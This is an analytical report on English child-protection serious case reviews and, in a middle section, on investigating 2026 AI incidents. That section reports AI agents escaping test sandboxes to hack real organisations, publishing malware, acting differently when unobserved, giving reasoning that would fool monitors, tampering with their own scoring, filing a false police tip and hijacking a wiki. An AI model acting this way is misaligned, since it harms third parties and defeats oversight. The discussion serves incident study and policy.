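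Dickens and colleagues call these "powerful human reasons" for keeping quiet, though perhaps not good ones. The health visitor could also misremember, or choose the most flattering explanation. Sometimes the simple answer is right. A conscientious colleague with the same caseload might have telephoned, and Laming would have been entitled to ask why the health visitor had not.

Passing the information on might not have been enough either. The last national overview, covering 2017–19, often found that one agency had told others about a risk but the others had not accepted or understood it. A computer system can make this worse if senders assume that a delivered message has been read and understood.

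### What changed after the Munro Review

Munro recommended in 2011 that all serious case reviews use systems analysis. The government's 2013 guidance allowed boards to use her preferred approach or any other that met certain principles. Researchers who studied the reviews from 2011–14 counted at least nine methods.

The reports became shorter and made fewer recommendations. They averaged 47 recommendations in 2009–11, about seven in the next two overviews, and 10 in a sample of 33 reviews from 2017–19. Their average length fell from 48 pages in 2011–14 to 33 in the 2017–19 sample.

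Seven recommendations are easier to carry out than 47, but systems analysis may not be the only reason the number fell. Ofsted had stopped grading the reports, and from 2010 boards had to publish them in full unless they had a strong reason not to, so authors had new readers to consider. The researchers who studied the 2011–14 reviews also noticed that authors had begun to separate "learning points" from recommendations, so some of the missing 40 may have been relabelled as learning points.

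Staff became much more involved in reviews. By 2014–17, according to that period's overview, it had become "unthinkable" to hold a review without them. Families also took part more often. One reviewer said that meeting a mother with learning difficulties had been crucial, because until then nobody had properly grasped how much she understood.

Some reviews led to practical changes. After one, local agencies offered hotel staff, taxi drivers and pub workers free training in recognising and reporting child sexual exploitation. Dickens and colleagues give this as an example of useful learning whose effect is hard to measure. They also quote a workshop participant who said "a huge industry" had grown up around the reviews, with little evidence that they changed the system.

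### The Wood review and the new system

In 2016 Alan Wood, who was reviewing local safeguarding boards for the government, called the serious case review a "discredited model". He found that people still saw it as a way of assigning responsibility, despite years of assurances that its purpose was learning. The reviews were expensive and slow, and often ended in predictable recommendations such as better information sharing. Wood proposed replacing them with rapid local inquiries and a national system for learning from the results.

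Preston-Shoot, in *What is Really Wrong with Serious Case Reviews?*, disputed both the analysis and the remedy. He accepted that the findings had become repetitive but attributed this to an overly simple idea of how organisations change. If a board responds to a sound recommendation with only a memo, the next review will probably find the same problem, whatever its method. He also thought that existing methods could involve staff well, and that the government could refine the system without replacing it.

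The government agreed with Wood. Since 2018, local agencies have carried out a rapid review soon after a serious incident and then decided whether they would learn more from a full practice review. The national Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel oversees the system and can commission its own reviews.

Later evidence gives some support to both Wood and Preston-Shoot. A study of practice reviews from 2021 found that half of those it examined in depth had added nothing to the rapid review's findings, which suggests that Wood was right about the value of a quick inquiry. After one rapid review, for example, family doctors were told to check exactly how an adult who brought in a child was related to that child. But the full reviews took a median of 58 weeks after the rapid review, and one took more than two and a half years. In 1988 the government had hoped for two or three weeks. Delays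 persisted after the old model was replaced, as Preston-Shoot might have expected.

### The 2025 research for the national panel

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025) examined how the new system works. Researchers interviewed ten local partnerships twice each, along with eight reviewers, 15 front-line staff and four family members, and held group discussions with 55 people from the police and the health service. They concluded that a "radical" shift towards systems analysis was still needed. Munro had used the same word in 2011.

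This is a small sample, and some of the people involved had a stake in the findings. Sheila Fish, the Learning Together guide's first author, was an associate on the project, and six of the eight reviewers had experience of or training in her institute's methods. They were unlikely to reject systems analysis, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little of it was happening, since many of the reviews were their own work.

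The researchers found that most reviews were still better at describing what had happened than explaining why. England had no shared framework to help reviewers identify the causes of an incident, although the NHS has one for patient safety and Wood had proposed a national learning framework in 2016. When people talked about learning, they nearly always meant more training, a new policy or a revised form. Local partnerships turned each review into briefings that staff could read in seven minutes. One participant called this "the cottage industry of learning", and a health professional objected that it was based on the assumption that staff lacked knowledge, when the real obstacles were culture, leadership and resources.

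Attempts to write better recommendations may be part of the problem. Critics had complained for years that recommendations were bland and that nobody could tell whether an agency had carried them out. Partnerships therefore came to prefer SMART recommendations, which they could track and audit. A partnership can easily confirm that 200 social workers attended a course by June. It is much harder to set a deadline for those workers to become confident enough to challenge a doctor, and no local partnership can promise more hospital places for teenagers with severe mental illness. The researchers warned that this preference might be leading reviewers to recommend changes only for front-line staff and to add new layers of instructions.

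One reviewer, for example, described asking a partnership to find a way to increase staff's confidence and understanding of a subject. The partnership wanted to change the recommendation to one for a written policy. The reviewer refused, saying that a policy might help but would not fix the problem. If the reviewer had agreed, the partnership could have written the policy, recorded the action as complete and left the staff as unsure as before. In this way, a review method designed to get away from compliance culture could become part of it.

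Agencies can ignore vague recommendations. The reviewer instead specified the result and let the partnership choose how to reach it. This approach does not solve the problems that only the government can solve. Some reviewers left these out because they believed the national panel was not interested, and others because everybody knew about them already. A participant from the health service said one review did not mention the shortage of mental health places for teenagers because it was "a given". The researchers recommended that the government respond every year to the main recommendations in national reviews.

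Staff also still feared blame. Partnerships and reviewers generally described the group meetings with staff as positive, but staff had more mixed feelings. Some felt inferior or even scapegoated, especially if they had played a large part in the case. Some meetings had more than 30 people. One practitioner described hearing about a review and immediately thinking about "your registration", the licence to practise. Several said they would rather have talked to the reviewer alone, as the 2008 guide had recommended.

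### The Child Protection Authority and the case for studying ordinary work

The government plans to use the panel as the basis for a new national body, the Child Protection Authority. A national inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended such a body in 2022. In June 2026 the children's commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, demanded that the government open the authority immediately (Eichler, 2026, *Government urged to create child protection authority 'today'*).

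The following month the government said the authority would be able to compel people to attend its meetings and direct councils to deal with failures. The association of directors of children's services wanted these powers to be "proportionate" and focused on improving results (Lepper, 2026, *Directors warning over proposed powers for child protection authority*). A body with such powers could act on the national and local problems that reviewers now leave out. It could also make staff more guarded if they thought what they told a reviewer might lead to an order against their council.

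Chris Mills, a retired social worker and researcher, thinks the government should reconsider the whole plan. In *Focus on what went wrong isn't making child protection safer*, he argues that there is no evidence that decades of inquiries and reviews have made any child safer. Serious incidents are a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of the work, so even an excellent review of one will reveal little about how staff usually keep children safe. The recommendations come from experts remote from the job, and staff often respond with resentment or token compliance.

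Mills would put the money into studying ordinary practice. Social workers would have time to reflect on their cases, debrief after each piece of work, and tell managers what had helped and what had got in the way. They would also ask children and young people what they thought of the service. Mills adds that none of this would work unless staff could talk openly without fear of discipline.

Mills is right that nobody has shown that the reviews save lives. But deaths are so rare, and so many other things change at the same time, that a real benefit would be hard to detect. He offers no evidence that his alternative saves lives either. The best argument for it is that studies of ordinary work have found things that reviews of deaths could easily miss. The researchers who watched five councils use their assessment forms saw risky shortcuts before anyone knew whether a child would come to harm,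 so hindsight could not distort what they saw. They also saw good checks by managers that other offices could copy.

Unlike a debriefing, a review of a death holds agencies to account in public and, according to Dickens and colleagues, is in some ways a memorial to the child. But reviews and debriefings compete for the same people's time. The 2025 researchers proposed a trial in which a few areas would choose their own priorities for review, possibly do fewer reviews of serious incidents, and spend some of the time saved on cases that had gone well. If those areas chose not to examine a death in full, they would have to explain that choice to the child's family.

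## How AI incidents are investigated

England reviews child deaths, but usually not cases in which a child narrowly escaped harm. The new AI laws similarly require companies to report incidents only if they do enough damage. Most of what went wrong with AI models in 2026 probably fell below that threshold, so the public learned about it from journalists and voluntary company reports.

### What companies must report, and how soon

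The laws differ in their definitions and deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions, and The Paypers reported New York's deadline.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest |
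| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
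| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours |

The European duty will apply to providers of high-risk AI systems once the EU's postponed rules for them take effect. The American duties apply to frontier developers. New York's legislators first planned a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Nearly everything in the table has to cause harm before anyone must report it. The exception is a model deceiving its developer, which need not be reported if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a hospital's computers and a monitor stops it just before it succeeds. The developer learns almost as much about the agent as if the attack had worked, but none of the three laws clearly requires the developer to report the attempt.

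Near misses are worth studying because disasters are too rare to learn much from. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. A duty to report every near miss could bury the useful reports, as Amazon's reports of abuse images did. A regulator could instead ask for a sample, or only for cases in which a model got past a safeguard.

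The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped the tests that day, had found three break-ins by the next day, and published a report within a week.

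Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment they were using. Three models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

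In this first report, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It meant that the models had misread their situation and were not pursuing bad aims. Anthropic admitted that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran or read the records more carefully afterwards.

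A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It also said that the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* went further, reporting tests in which investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that were shown the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely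 on what Claude said it believed".

This revision counts in Anthropic's favour, because the July explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models. The investigators could also re-run a model under changed conditions, whereas a child protection reviewer can only ask a social worker what she would have done if the hospital's letter had arrived. Re-running a model partly corrects for hindsight bias, although the model may behave differently in a reconstruction.

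Asking the model to explain itself was less reliable. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning described everything as a simulation, which would have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to miss the incident. The supervisor in the case of the baby with the fractured skull made a similar mistake by relying on the social worker's account instead of the file.

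#### The search for causes in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the behaviour. In an experiment it described in August, it trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. This makes flawed training a plausible cause of the July incidents but doesn't show that it was the cause. By September the company had found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning had not become more common during the training runs it examined.

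#### A fourth incident and a second tester

The prospect of an outside inquiry improved Anthropic's internal one. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found records that the first search had missed. They revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

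Mythos 5 had also gone beyond the limits of its task in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their standard practice at the time but no longer is. An accidental connection therefore cannot explain those nine runs, which is good evidence that the configuration was only part of the problem.

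#### Remedies

Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and watch the run as it happens. The testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first statement remains true if someone leaves the connection open.

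A checklist like this could turn into paperwork, with a contractor ticking "environment sealed" much as a social worker might tick "child seen alone". Anthropic reduced that risk by also asking testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the evaluation starts, since a successful escape would show that the environment was not sealed.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

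Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It covers less serious conduct, such as models working around restrictions on websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and called the impact minimal.

In one case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

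According to that explanation, a list of rules had a gap. The easiest fix would be to add another rule, which is how child protection procedures multiplied. Anthropic instead cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. This is safer, but tests on imitation websites may reveal less about how a model behaves on real ones.

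The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its records on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had missed it because the notification went to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic reported it publicly on 9 October, 83 days after the tip was sent, and 72 of those days had passed before anyone knew there was anything to report.

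### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. How quickly the company disclosed an incident seems to have depended on how it classified the incident. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and told the public the next day. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. OpenAI classed that as misalignment, similar to some odd behaviour it had already written about, and did not disclose it for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

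The owners of a hijacked website have the same need to know about the hijacking under either label. OpenAI conceded that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand".

The delay was longer in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

- 19 June: an internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending without the usual safeguards, breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
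- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after a review of billions of past runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a weakness.

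OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the breach, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't hear about it until nine days later. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He had a point, but his own government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

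In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and that the team had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The email contained enough detail to help Services Australia fix the portal, but no explanation of why the agent had moved from research to hacking.

OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. If SB 53 had covered the breach, the 15-day reporting limit would have expired by 27 August, but OpenAI would have had to report to an office in California. A systems analysis would start with the causes of the 29-day delay. The security team may have had hundreds of other findings to check, or lawyers may have needed to approve the wording. Perhaps nobody knew whom to contact, which would explain why OpenAI used a public inbox. A shorter deadline would help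 speed up legal approval but would do little if nobody knew whom to contact.

The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by Australian agencies, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### A systems analysis of the Mythos 5 incident

Investigators using the Learning Together method examine why each decision made sense at the time to the person who made it. Anthropic's report of the malicious software is a good case for trying the method, because the company also published a record of the run. The September assessment is mainly about the model, so most of what is known about the people involved comes from the July and August reports.

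| Question | What Anthropic has answered | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened during the run? | Almost everything | Little of importance |
| How did the situation look to the model? | A great deal, from its written reasoning and the re-runs | Where its biased reasoning came from |
| Why did the set-up seem safe to the people who approved it? | A test with fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" | Who approved it, what they checked and what they knew |
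| What else were those people dealing with? | Nothing specific to this test | Their workload, and whether a release date was near |
| How did the two companies work together? | They misunderstood each other about internet access | What each thought it had agreed, and who was meant to check |
| What might go wrong elsewhere? | Other tests relied on the same single defence | Whether other developers' contractors have similar gaps |

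The table gives much more detail about the model than about the people, but the phrase about fictional targets offers a clue about the people. The runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody has an obvious reason to watch a test for that long if everyone thinks of it as a sealed exercise with invented companies.

Experience would also have reassured them. The July report identified six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A staff member who read a random 1% of the records would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. The open connection may have appeared in many more runs, which would have made it easier to find for someone looking for it. Still, "we could have reviewed the records more thoroughly" sounds more damning now than it would have in April.

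"Misunderstanding" explains little about the cause of the incident, just as "information was not shared" explained little in serious case reviews. An engineer at Irregular might have left the connection open because another customer's tests needed it. Anthropic's staff might have asked whether the environment was sealed and received an answer about a different one. Or each company might have assumed that the other had checked. The new rule that testers must verify the seal before every evaluation would help in all three cases, so Anthropic may have found a good remedy without publishing the cause. But the rule would not help if staff had noticed the problem and were afraid to delay a release.

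Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model, so it is reasonable to ask whether time pressure played a part. Neither the July nor the August report mentions a deadline in connection with the break-ins. Anthropic was franker about training in the August report. It wrote that by the spring of 2026, staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Like a good account of an overloaded social work team, that passage describes the conditions staff worked under as well as the mistake.

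The July report ends with an appeal to "blameless postmortem culture", a practice from software engineering in which staff examine a failure without looking for a culprit. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That was fair to Irregular and probably helped the two companies cooperate. But a report can describe the decisions without naming who made them. Fish and colleagues wanted reviewers to record an error, judge it and explain it, and Anthropic's public account of the set-up mostly records the error.

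METR could fill these gaps. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as it needs. The inquiry will add most if METR examines what the models did and also asks the staff who approved the tests about their reasoning.

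### Research on investigating AI incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework that draws on investigations of human error. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors are choices in a model's development, such as its training data or its standing instructions.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request or a tool with too much access.
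- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

System factors and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. In the Mythos 5 incident, the open connection and the false statement about it were contextual factors, and the misreading of evidence was a cognitive error. Any flaw in training would be a system factor. Investigators need different evidence for each of the three, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep records of what the agent did, documents about how they built the system, and information about its tools. Public databases rarely contain this material because it can be sensitive.

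Their best example of a system factor is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" might have combined to cause the problem. Munro said much the same about reforms to English child protection.

Ezell and colleagues describe four kinds of system factor: training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools. They say the list is not exhaustive, and they assume that organisational practices contribute to incidents. But an investigator who used only these four categories would have no obvious place to record a rushed approval or an absent supervisor. The aviation classification they cite has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, which AI investigators could borrow.

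The July 2026 paper by Sidhu and colleagues raises some more basic problems. One is that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents because four hit the same company, and the British institute's nine runs could be counted as one incident or nine. A regulator comparing companies would need a common rule, because otherwise a developer could improve its figures by changing how it counts.

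Outsiders who study AI incidents mostly have to rely on news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from media reports. Only 48 included a public response from a company or another organisation involved. Large technology companies often gave no formal response even when it was well known who had built and run the system. Organisations that suffered harm tended to get fuller responses than individuals, though the evidence for this is tentative. The database is a skewed sample because journalists cover some failures and not others.

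Richards and colleagues point to one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Transport regulators investigated the crash and published reports, from which Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could do so because the investigators had legal powers and did not work for the company.

### Whether to separate reporting from liability

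American pilots can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the regulator learns of an unintentional violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause, and its conclusions are not admissible in a lawsuit for damages.

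Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, credits shared records of accidents with much of the improvement in airline safety. Better aircraft and training helped too, so it is hard to say how much the records contributed. But confidential reporting gives airlines information that pilots would otherwise have good reason to withhold.

AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. The law does not make them report most near misses, and any admission may help someone sue them. Their employees also know that a frank account could be used in court. A promise to protect staff works only if it binds the people who can punish them, and English safeguarding boards could not protect staff from regulators or courts.

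The events of 2026 partly weaken this argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI published dozens of pages about their failures without any such protection. They may have published because they feared that someone else would reveal the failures first, as happened with the wiki. Outsiders also cannot tell which incidents the companies left out.

The case for accountability is stronger for AI companies than for pilots. Aviation's confidential reporting system mainly protects individuals, and an airline must still compensate crash victims. Protecting an AI company from lawsuits because it reported an incident would go much further. It could also hide information, since much of what the public knows about OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker came from journalists and the victims' lawyers. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers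 that readers could often guess which one filed a report.

A narrower version of the aviation model would avoid most of these problems. Companies and their employees could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot fine them, while courts kept their power to award damages for actual harm. The protection would cover employees who described their own honest mistakes, but not a company that hid an incident.

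The false murder tip shows that a scheme for reporting near misses in confidence would need a firm limit. Nobody acted on the tip, so Anthropic could have reported it confidentially as a near miss, and the Philadelphia police might never have learned that an AI model had invented a witness. However the confidential report is handled, a company should have to tell the people its model has misled, or whose systems it has entered, within days of finding out.

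## What happened when social workers were given more discretion

The Munro Review's final report made 15 recommendations, only one of which was to change how agencies reviewed children's deaths. Most of the others concerned everyday work with families, and Munro warned ministers against choosing only the ones they liked. She wrote that services would not improve as hoped if ministers cut the rules without helping staff learn from their work, and that social workers could never show they could manage without the rules if ministers waited for proof before removing them.

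### What Munro asked for and what the government did

Munro wanted the government to keep the rules that agencies need to work together, and to reduce the rest of its guidance to principles for professionals to apply to each case using their own judgment.

Some of the social workers' judgments would turn out badly, so Munro also adapted ten principles on risk from a list by senior police officers. One was that people should judge a risky decision by how well the professional made it, not by what happened afterwards. She argued that child protection has no completely safe option. If councils removed every child they suspected was being harmed, those children would face different risks in care.

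The government adopted much of what she proposed, but not all of it.

| What Munro recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cut the statutory guidance back to essential rules and principles | The 2013 edition had 97 pages, down from 390 |
| Drop the separate "initial" and "core" assessments and their deadlines | The government merged the two assessments in 2013 but set a limit of 45 working days |
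| Inspect without notice, and look at whether children were helped | Ofsted made its full child protection inspections unannounced in 2012, but since 2018 it has usually given about a week's notice |
| Have a principal social worker in every council, a senior manager who still works with families and can tell other managers what staff think | Councils created the posts |
| Appoint a chief social worker in government | Isabelle Trowler took the children's post in 2013 |
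| Improve training, with a new College of Social Work to build expertise | The government paid for fast-track training schemes, but the college closed in 2015 |
| Place a legal duty on councils and their partners to provide enough early help for families | The government decided not to legislate |

The 45-day limit was the sum of the two old ones, which had allowed ten working days for an initial assessment and 35 for a core assessment. The government had removed the intermediate deadline but kept the final one. Munro published a progress report in 2012, before some of these changes were made. According to a summary by Iriss, a Scottish charity that works on social services, the report concluded that reform was moving in the right direction but needed to move faster.

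### Eight councils without the usual deadlines

Between March and September 2011, before changing the rules for everyone, ministers gave eight councils permission to set some of them aside. All eight could replace the two assessments with one, and six could also ignore the ten-day and 35-day limits. The Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre's *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2012) is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government removes a rule and changes little else. It draws on documents from all eight councils and, in three of them, on 22 case files and interviews with 40 people, 33 of whom were social workers or their managers.

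Six of the eight councils promptly set limits, at either 35 or 45 working days, and most interviewees were glad to have an upper limit. But nearly all the social workers and managers preferred the single assessment to the old system. They could visit at a time that suited the family, go back to check something, or wait for another agency's information before reaching a view. The new forms had fewer tick boxes, and the assessments read more like an account of a child's life.

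The effect on social workers' time was less clear. Some said they spent less time on recording and more with families. Others used the extra days to collect more information, which they then had to analyse and write up. Community Care, reporting on the study, noted that families had received more visits.

The researchers rated 13 of the 22 assessments and eight of the 17 plans as good. They had chosen the files to cover a range of ages and outcomes, so the ratings are not a measure of how good the work was across the councils or whether it had improved. Some old weaknesses remained. Social workers had seen and spoken to the children but did not always find good ways to draw them out, the assessments often left out fathers and other men, and hardly any explicitly used research.

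The ten-day limit had also been useful because, to finish an initial assessment in time, a social worker had to see the child within days and a manager had to read and approve the result. Without the limit, the computer system did not necessarily remind anyone to do either. At least three councils therefore set new deadlines for seeing the child. One required a visit on the same day for a section 47 enquiry and within four days of allocation for other cases.

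Simple cases also began to stay open longer. Under the old deadline, a social worker who found nothing wrong would write up the visit and close the case. Now social workers could put off the write-up to do more urgent work, which left the family waiting. One professional pointed out that an open case was "a good defence why you shouldn't be allocated more work".

Without the deadline, managers had to pay closer attention to assessments. Lyn Burns, an assistant director in Cumbria, one of the eight councils, told Community Care that once "the security blanket of timescales is removed", managers had to make sure staff were confident in their practice. Several councils had a supervisor discuss each case early and agree how much assessment it needed. This probably suits families better than a fixed number of days, but it takes up a supervisor's time in every case.

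### Hackney's small teams

Hackney, in east London, had begun a much larger change in 2007, three years before ministers commissioned the Munro Review. Under its model, called Reclaiming Social Work, small units shared their cases, whereas in most councils a manager gives each case to one social worker and supervises that person. A consultant social worker led each unit, which also included another social worker, a children's practitioner, a half-time clinician such as a family therapist, and a coordinator who handled administration.

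The units met regularly to discuss the families they worked with. They used systemic practice, a family therapy approach in which staff look for the causes of a problem in the relationships between people rather than in one person. If a teenager kept running away, for example, the unit might ask what happened at home just before he left and who went to look for him. Staff could also act on many requests from families without first asking a manager.

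Munro included Hackney's own account of the model as a case study in her final report. The council reported that the number of children in its care had fallen from 354 in March 2008 to 276 in December 2010, a drop of 22%. It also reported better morale, less sickness and less use of temporary staff.

She knew the model well because she had co-written an evaluation of it that Hackney commissioned and received in April 2010. Staff in the new units rated their work and working environment much more highly than staff in the remaining traditional teams. But only 16 people from the traditional teams replied, a response rate of 13%, compared with 66 people, or 57%, from the units. According to Community Care, the evaluators found that stress was lower overall in the units, but there were new strains. Working so closely together could itself be stressful, and each unit had only two people qualified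 to respond to section 47 cases.

Forrester, Westlake and colleagues (2013), in *Reclaiming Social Work*, pointed out two further problems with the 2010 evaluation. Most of the fall in the number of children in care came between 2005 and 2007, before Hackney introduced the units. Hackney had also made all its staff reapply for their jobs and did not rehire many of them, so the units may have done better partly because they had different staff.

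Forrester and his colleagues then compared an inner London council that used the units with two councils that had conventional teams. They watched staff at work, surveyed workers and parents, and recorded social workers interviewing actors who played parents. The results favoured the units on almost every measure:

- Staff found the work more rewarding and were somewhat less anxious. They scored their confidence in their own decisions and the support they had for making them at 3.80 out of 5, against 3.54 in one of the other councils.
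- In the interviews with actors, social workers from the units showed more empathy while still raising their concerns about the child.
- Parents rated the service more highly. Parents and workers agreed more closely about eight of the nine family problems that the researchers asked about, although only three of the differences were statistically significant.
- Each family saw two to three times as much of its workers.

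The last difference came largely from smaller caseloads. Workers in the units had fewer families to divide their time between. They also spent a little more of their week with families, but not enough for the researchers to rule out chance. The council had reduced caseloads before it set up the units, and managers had to keep them low by closing cases or turning them away, which could leave some children without help. Forrester and colleagues replied that overloaded social workers also neglect some of their families, but do it quietly and carry the risk alone.

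The study did not measure whether children were safer. Both conventional councils were in serious difficulty at the time, which may have made the units look better by comparison. Still, the researchers started out sceptical and ended up convinced. They thought sharing cases mattered most, because anyone who settled on a view of a family had to defend it to colleagues who also knew the family.

Ofsted lowered its grade for Hackney's children's services from "good" in 2016 to "requires improvement" in 2019. By then Steve Goodman and Isabelle Trowler, who had designed the model, had long since left. The lower grade shows that the units could not guarantee good work once other things had changed. It does not prove that the units had failed, because an inspection grade covers far more than how a council arranges its teams.

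### Copying the model in five councils

In 2014 the government launched the Children's Social Care Innovation Programme, which spent about £200 million on new ways of working. One of its first projects aimed to strengthen Hackney's model in Buckinghamshire, Derbyshire, Harrow, Hull and Southwark.

In *Scaling and deepening the Reclaiming Social Work model*, Bostock, Forrester and colleagues (2017) scored 67 meetings between workers and families in the new units and in ordinary teams. The workers in the new units were significantly more skilled, and their scores were the highest the researchers had found in more than 500 recordings across seven councils.

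The researchers also examined which parts of the model were associated with better work. Staff trained in systemic practice scored 2.99 on average, and those without the training scored 2.44. Having a clinician take part in the unit's case discussions seemed to matter more. Staff in units that had this scored 3.64 with families, compared with 2.52 in units that didn't. But councils had not assigned clinicians or training at random. They may have given both to teams that were already good, and they had selected the most highly trained group, the consultant social workers, partly for their ability.

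The evidence about children was much thinner. Too few parents gave a second interview for the researchers to compare how families had fared. Children from two of the 22 families in the comparison group went into care and none from the units did, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Specialist units for teenagers took on 119 young people whom local panels considered at high risk of entering care, and 25 of them entered it. That was far better than the project's target of keeping half at home, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have stayed at home anyway.

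Bostock and Newlands (2020), in *Scaling and deepening the Reclaiming Social Work model*, followed up the five councils three years after the project ended, using figures for all five and new interviews and surveys from some. The number of children in need, on child protection plans or in care had fallen in two councils and risen in the other three. By then, Ofsted had rated two of the five good, one as requiring improvement and two inadequate.

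Only one of the five councils still had all the main parts of the model: systemic training, small units, group discussion of cases, clinicians and extra administrative support. It also had the largest fall in the number of children at risk, and the share of its children who returned home after time in care rose from 33% to 47%. Bostock and Newlands concluded that keeping the model was associated with better results for families. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on one council. A council with stable leaders and enough money would find it easier to keep an expensive model going, and might have improved without it.

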